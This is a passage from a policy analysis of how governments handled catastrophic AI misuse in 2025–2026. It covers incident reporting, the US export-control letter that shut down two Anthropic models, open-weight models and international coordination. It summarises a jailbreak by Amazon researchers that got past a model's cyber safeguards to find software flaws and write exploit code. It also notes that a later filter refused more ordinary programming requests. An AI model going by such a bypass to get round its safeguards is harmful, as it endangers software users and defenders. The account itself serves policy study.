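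Early reporting competes with the response for investigators' time. Anthropic needed ten days to map the 2025 campaign. Under the Code's five-day limit, a company in a similar position could have to file its first report about halfway through its investigation, with investigators doing some of the writing. Coates warned Congress that fragmented regulation can slow defenders down. Publicity can also show attackers what investigators know, which California's legislators gave as a reason for keeping incident reports confidential.

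A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard. The EU's rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing should weaken that incentive, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

These objections make a strong case against reporting every blocked request, but a much weaker one against short deadlines for serious events. Both states let a company correct its first report later, and the Code lets it submit an incomplete report and group similar incidents. Companies could report near misses to the authorities as regular totals, with details of only the worst. Aviation has collected reports of near misses through a confidential channel for decades. California already has a confidential channel for developers' quarterly assessments of internal risk, and companies could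 use it to submit the totals.

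## Restricting access to a model judged dangerous

Incident reports reach officials only after someone has misused a model. A government that considers a model too dangerous for general use may want to limit access before that happens, or withdraw a model that people are already using. In the spring and early summer of 2026, the US government did both with Anthropic's strongest models, although Congress had never given it a power designed for this.

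### Four ways to limit access

A developer can release a model only to people who defend important software and networks, or let officials examine it before release. A government can require a licence or, most drastically, order the developer to withdraw a model already in use.

| Option | Who decides | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release to defenders | The developer | None, because a company can choose its customers |
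| Voluntary government review | The developer, after officials have seen the model | None over the company, though a president can tell agencies to offer a review |
| Licensing | A regulator, before release | A statute |
| Order to withdraw | A regulator or minister, after release | A statute that covers both the model and the way people use it |

According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a president could not lawfully create a compulsory licence by executive order without an existing or new statute to authorise it. Congress has passed none of the bills before it. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to have a model taken off the market. The US Commerce Department had no comparable statute in June, so it used export controls.

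### Mythos Preview goes to defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The company believed that such models could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

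When the maintainer of a widely used program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who never use the model. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

This advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino, put Chinese AI about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. UK AISI's study of cyber skills put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones. By those estimates, defenders had from April until some time between August and December. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that the same approach would help less with biology,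 because developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment take much longer than repairing software.

The government soon influenced who could access the model. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials reportedly cited a shortage of computing power as an important reason.

### The shelved order of May

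Officials disagreed about how much further to go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, wanted a system like the one for new drugs, in which the maker must prove a product is safe before selling it. The White House drafted a much milder executive order. Under the text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers could volunteer to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

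President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, had telephoned the president and passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and help China. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted it signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory testing.

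Ninety days is a long time in the AI industry: Frazier and Rozenshtein cited a recent three-month span in which companies released six models. They doubted that CAISI had the staff to review that many, but thought the drawbacks were worth accepting. They warned that without an agreed process, the White House would have to improvise under pressure when a threat arrived, "a recipe for overreach". Their article appeared on 26 May, 17 days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

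### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June that cut the 90 days to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Its director uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. Agencies had 60 days to design this process.

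For example, a developer planning to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 September could give officials access from 2 August, 30 days earlier. The order does not say when the model could be released to the public, so the stage limited to trusted partners could last indefinitely. Just Security notes that news reports of a 30-day review before public release therefore misread the order.

The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the purpose of the review as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless expects that a voluntary scheme could become an expected standard if most companies join, and warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold.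 The tests cover only cyber capability, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, before agencies had built the review process, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

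Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

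Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. It lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, without first publishing a rule or consulting anyone. Most export controls, by contrast, are public rules that apply to listed goods or destinations. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never used one this broadly.

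The letter covered foreigners inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, the law treats the release as an export to Canada.

Anthropic could not apply such a rule to its customers that evening. An internet address shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship, so a French citizen in Texas looks the same online as an American neighbour. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many people also reach the models through another company's software. Anthropic may then know which company is paying but not who typed the question. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

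### What the jailbreak showed

The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. They had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Mayer Brown cites public reports that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including the ability to find previously unknown flaws.

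Anthropic disputed this. In its first statement, it called the flaws it had seen minor and already known, and said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code.

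If those tests are right, the shutdown took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government did not publish evidence against the conclusion. Anthropic's account does not rule out that a small hole in the filters might have led to a bigger one, and officials could not have ruled that out on 12 June.

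### Partial access, OpenAI's model and the lifting

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The public version stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government was satisfied with the people who would use it.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, but only for a small group of customers. The White House's cyber and science offices had raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The government requested the limited release but did not order it. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback on them. In OpenAI's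 own tests, the model found flaws in two web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, which put it below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objects to making such a process the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. The delay ended in July, according to DW.

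The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

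Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but led to more refusals of ordinary programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. These terms resemble the conditions of a licence, but officials negotiated them privately with one company.

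### Whether access is an export

When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer is sent to Paris. The main legal objection is that the company exports nothing by answering. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

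The deemed-export rule has a similar difficulty, because it applies only when a company "releases" technology to a foreigner. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners generally, including Canadians and Japanese.

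The government never had to defend the letter in court. It could have pointed to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review expects the department would also have cited distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough access could then amount to a transfer of the technology, a danger Anthropic had often warned about. But the export regulations exempt finished software from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

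The letter's worldwide reach has a better practical defence. A ban on a few countries would have been easy to evade, because a Russian or Chinese agency could open an account in a third country. The scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure hid their locations and used resellers in much the same way. The risk of evasion explains why officials wanted a broad rule, but it does not give them the legal power to make one. The objectors have the stronger case under the existing regulations.

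No court has decided whether such a letter is lawful, so the department can send another. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with Canadian software developers working from Canada, sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

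### A power without a procedure

In 2025 and early 2026, the government had very few options between advising a company and ordering a shutdown. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before release, but no rule specified which results would justify a release or a recall. California's SB 53 required Anthropic to publish its own framework and follow it, but this did not help officials who disagreed with the company's judgement. As a result, a single report from another company was enough to override weeks of testing.

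The public could hardly judge whether the decision was sound, because the government did not set out its technical evidence. Even the letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Secrecy about the decision encouraged speculation, reported by Just Security, that the government was singling Anthropic out. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later counts against that explanation, though OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. Published criteria would have made it much easier to tell whether Anthropic was singled out.

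The letter's main strength was its speed. Both models were offline within hours, and Anthropic had a tighter filter in place 18 days later. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, a process that took months would have been useless. But the shutdown also stopped defenders from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, and The Next Web reports that UK AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models.

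It may also have made companies less willing to talk to officials. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a developer that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model might now hesitate to report them. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has also proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how little work an attacker needs to use them, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, though it might score high on the last because asking a model to fix code is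 an obvious thing to try. Officials would still have to decide how to weigh those two scores.

A statute could still let officials act quickly, for example by allowing an immediate order that lapses after two weeks unless they justify it in writing and an independent reviewer supports their reasons.

### Models that nobody can recall

The letter worked because the weights of both models were on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, thousands of people might have had copies by 12 June, and switching off its own service would not have affected those copies. The law is also weaker for published weights. Harvard Law Review notes that the export regulations exempt widely disseminated software, an exception that reflects the constitutional protection of free speech.

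The case for restricting open weights is that their release cannot be undone. Officials who approve a closed model can take its filters into account. If Fable's weights were public, anyone could remove its safeguards, so officials would have to judge it as if everyone had a version at least as permissive as Mythos 5. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the standard for approving an open model may therefore be prohibitively high. A mistake would also be hard to repair, particularly in biology, where no software update can remove the danger.

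Supporters of releasing model weights can point to the events of June. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies that the US government can have a model withdrawn with almost no notice, and that they may need open models they can own. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Open weights also let a hospital search its own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone.

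Another argument for release is that banning one model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one. This is persuasive for a model well behind the frontier. It does not apply to the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because releasing that model ends the months in which only defenders have the ability.

American policy in 2025 favoured the open release of model weights. In January the departing Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights but exempted published weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. The AI Action Plan, released in July, left the decision to publish weights to developers and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It described these models as valuable to start-ups and researchers,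 and as a way to make American technology the world's standard.

By late 2026 many American companies were building on Chinese open models instead. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). It lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among the users. Companies use the models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The chairs consider this dependence a security risk and think it would take years to undo. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop more American open models.

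Those proposals might protect the government's suppliers from a flawed or hostile model, but they would do little against catastrophic misuse, because an attacker can download a Chinese model without a federal contract. More American open models would give companies an alternative to Chinese ones, but would also increase the number of capable models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend that CAISI prepare tests for open models on the assumption that the built-in safeguards will fail. Testers could remove a model's refusals before release and measure how much it then helps a novice or a hacker. The developer could publish the weights if the model helped only a little, and otherwise let defenders use it first. The test results would be a better basis for deciding than a general preference for or against openness, and testing would reduce the risk of a sudden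 ban after the first scare. It would work only for developers willing or obliged to submit their models before release. Once a dangerous Chinese model is public, the only response left is to strengthen defences.

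## Coordinating between countries

A government can restrict a model at home and still face an attacker who downloads a similar one from abroad or orders DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Countries can narrow such gaps together in four ways. They can share evidence, so that their ministers work from the same facts. They can make their tests comparable, so that one institute can rely on another's results. They can agree on common limits, such as a ban on publicly releasing models with a particular ability. They can also respond jointly, for instance by warning each other about a stolen model.

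Between January 2025 and December 2026, governments made the most progress on shared evidence and began work on comparable tests. They did not agree on common limits. Their only arrangement for joint response is an alert channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

### Paris and New Delhi

The AI summits began at Bletchley as a place to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI (TIME, 2026), but their subject had changed by the time the fourth one met in India.

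| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by | 61 countries and regional blocs, including China | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the United States, China and Britain |
| Declined | The United States and Britain | None of the main AI powers |
| On misuse | A short passage on trust and safety | "Secure and trusted" systems as one of several themes |
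| Binding commitments | None | None |

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Paris, 2025) covers only civil uses of AI. Its passage on safety praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the companies' promises and mentions future work on transparency and information integrity. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

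The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, DW reported. A British spokesperson, quoted in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. Britain's objection is more relevant to catastrophic misuse, because a statement about dangerous AI that leaves out weapons is of no use to a security ministry.

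India won broad support for the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists 88 signatory countries, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. The declaration has seven pillars, most of them about sharing AI's benefits through science, skills and economic growth. It lists voluntary initiatives, including one to pool research capacity, but contains no concrete commitments.

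The day before governments published the declaration, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The United States could still endorse the declaration without contradicting him, because it sets no rules. On catastrophic misuse, neither summit produced evidence, tests, limits or a joint response. At Bletchley, governments had at least commissioned a scientific report, and at Seoul they had obtained the companies' promises and started the network of institutes. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

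### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, commissioned at the Bletchley summit, has continued even though its subject has become less central to later summits. Its mandate is to give governments evidence on general-purpose AI, and countries that agree on little else accept it because of how it is written.

A team of more than 30 people writes the International AI Safety Report under Yoshua Bengio, who has final responsibility for it. Subject specialists comment on early drafts. The full draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups, and a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The team considers the comments but has full discretion over the content, and the panel gives only technical feedback, so a government can't strike out a sentence. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary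 for policymakers line by line. UK AISI and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, provide the staff who run the process.

The report makes no policy recommendations. This rule makes it easier for rival governments to nominate experts, because doing so doesn't commit them to a position. It also means that a minister who reads that developers could not rule out their models helping a novice build a biological weapon must look elsewhere for advice on whether to block the next model.

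The second edition, published in February 2026, drops the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so misuse takes up a larger share of the report. Because a yearly report goes out of date quickly, the team also published two short updates between the editions, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards and risk management in November.

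The countries listed as nominating panel members for the second edition include China but not the United States, which took part in the first. American academics still helped write the report and American companies reviewed it, so the science probably suffered little, but US officials have less reason to treat the findings as their own.

Scientists have separately tried to agree on what to study next. The Singapore Consensus, the research agenda whose 2026 edition was mentioned at the start, grew out of an April 2025 meeting of researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions. Its first edition sorted the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. The agenda, which no government has to fund, rests on the premise that rivals can share some safety research, such as ways to measure a dangerous ability, without giving away a commercial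 or military lead.

### The network of institutes

The institutes' network, which has met since November 2024, works on making tests comparable. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

The members have run three joint testing exercises. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tried out common methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, testing its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. An exercise in early 2025 covered ten languages and found that models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, which matters for defending a model because an attacker can switch languages. Later that year members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led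 the work on cyberattacks. The members treated that exercise mainly as a study of testing methods and drew few conclusions about the models.

None of this work tested whether AI could help with biological or chemical weapons. There was a decent reason to omit such tests, because ten countries with different secrecy rules would have had to share questions that could themselves be dangerous. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold sensitive details of CBRN and cyber tests. But omitting these tests leaves the network's shared work concentrated on lesser harms, while the most important tests remain with a few national institutes.

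At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a response to the pace of AI development and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The American institute, now called CAISI, had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier, and the network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its account of its work with the network includes the aim of countering "authoritarian influence".

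The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for outside testing organisations and covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability, and keep settings and scoring rules consistent across evaluations. These details determine whether two results can be compared. Better software around a model can raise its score, so two institutes using different set-ups could easily disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

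The guidance lets two countries measure a model in the same way, but it does not include a pass mark, so they can still draw opposite conclusions about releasing it. The network's next task, in December 2026, is similar guidance for AI agents.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on how to govern it (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The United States, which had demanded a recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

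The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, two Chinese members and one Russian, all serving in a personal capacity. Bengio, who also leads the other international assessment, co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report, published in July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), is meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", much like Bengio's other report. It covers many more topics than that report, from jobs to children's rights, but covers weapons in less detail. Its summary warns that advanced AI may let novices do harm in biotechnology, cybersecurity and other fields.

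The panel has helped show which countries can act, finding that most, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It has also worked fairly quickly. By September it had published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face, which gave every member state an account from a source other than the companies involved. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the panel has to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The lopsided vote gave it legitimacy nearly everywhere except in the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

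The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, issued an 18-page summary in September, in which child protection stood out among the recurring themes. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from a research centre at New York University, argues that including every country gives the process its standing but also pulls it towards the lowest common denominator. New co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will run the second session in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Before a UN review in September 2027, they must also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities (Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026)), which would still fall far short of a limit on what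 anyone may release.

The Security Council has more power because it can bind every country. It did so in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. On 23 September 2026 France used its turn in the chair to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from frontier AI. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get, which would bring it within the Council's remit. The argument is sound, and extending the 2004 duties to AI would be a natural next step, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Kratsios told the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

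### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that would be forbidden everywhere, with some means of enforcement. Examples included AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction and the uncontrolled release of systems that could attack critical infrastructure. Ressa announced the call in the Assembly hall, five months before she joined the UN panel.

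With less than a month left, governments have agreed on no red lines, and the UN's timetable runs well into 2027. American opposition is the obvious reason. The call also did not settle how much help with a weapon is too much, which has been a problem for every national threshold.

### Verifying the ban on biological weapons

The next day, President Trump told the Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part, but he gave no design, budget or date for the system.

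AI could plausibly help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention by comparing what a country declares about its laboratories with satellite images, scientific papers and equipment purchases, and pointing inspectors to discrepancies. But as of December 2026 the convention has no verification system, which means no inspectors and no compulsory declarations. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can also look much the same from outside, so better analysis would be of limited use until states agreed to allow inspections. The United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

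### The G7's questionnaire

The G7 group of rich democracies took a more modest approach. Its Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023, and since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme based on it. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks and test and protect their models, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, took part in the first round.

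Developers are easier to compare when they answer the same questions than when each publishes its own safety framework. But the scheme remains voluntary, and nobody checks the answers. A company can also describe how it tests for biological risk without revealing what it found, so its answers are better evidence that it has a procedure than that the procedure works.

### Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to a joint response came from the United States and China, the two countries that compete hardest. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)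 prints both sides' wording, which is almost identical except that the Americans write "SI", for superintelligence, where the Chinese write "AI".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the sides exchange methods for testing models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). For example, if a criminal gang in one country used a model to shut down power stations in the other, that country might mistake the cyberattack for an act of war, and a quick message could help prevent retaliation.

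The channel's value depends on details that neither side has settled in public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November officials had not said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear what counts as an incident. A government might readily report an attack that both countries can see but hesitate to admit that spies had copied a dangerous model from one of its companies, even though an early warning would help most in that case. The presidents were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18–19 November.

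Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington a view of China's advances and weaknesses. China presumably expects the same. That shared interest may keep the talks going, though it also gives each side a reason to disclose little. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### What divides governments

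American opposition to international rules rests on sovereignty and competition. At the UN in September 2025, Kratsios rejected central control of AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He also argued in New Delhi that AI cannot lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The objection has merit because a limit that nobody can verify restrains only the countries that keep their word, and a training run is much harder to spot than a missile silo. To address this, Belfield proposes that an international agency inspect countries' regulation of frontier AI, much as nuclear inspectors check reactors, and that countries outside the system lose access to advanced chips.

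France and Spain have pressed for international rules. Spain's representative told the Assembly that AI needs "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Critics can fairly reply that countries with few or no frontier AI companies give up little by accepting limits on the frontier. But those countries also have the most to lose from decisions they can't influence. In June 2026, foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models, including Britain's testers, lost access overnight because of one American letter.

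For many other governments, getting AI at all is the more pressing problem. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, Uruguay's representative called for frameworks that give those countries a fair part in shaping AI. In a foreword to Bengio's report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asked for "responsible openness" of models and fair access to computing power and data.

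Access and safety conflict most directly over open-weight models. Nobody abroad can control a downloaded copy, which suits poorer countries but worries security officials. The two aims are easier to reconcile in testing. A health ministry that can examine a model itself is safer and less dependent, and money for training evaluators or screening DNA orders would serve both aims.

China sides with developing countries on access and with the Europeans on the need for international rules, provided the UN is at the centre. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council in 2025 that the world urgently needs a consensus on governing AI, and pointed to an initiative by Xi, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization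 that July, possibly based in Shanghai. When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue".

The UN suits China because it can count on broad support there and has no seat in the institutes' network. It is less clear how far China would accept a limit on its own developers. The summit declarations it has endorsed contain no such limit, and at home it handles catastrophic risk mostly through guidance. The United States could test this by offering a specific, checkable limit, but it has not done so.
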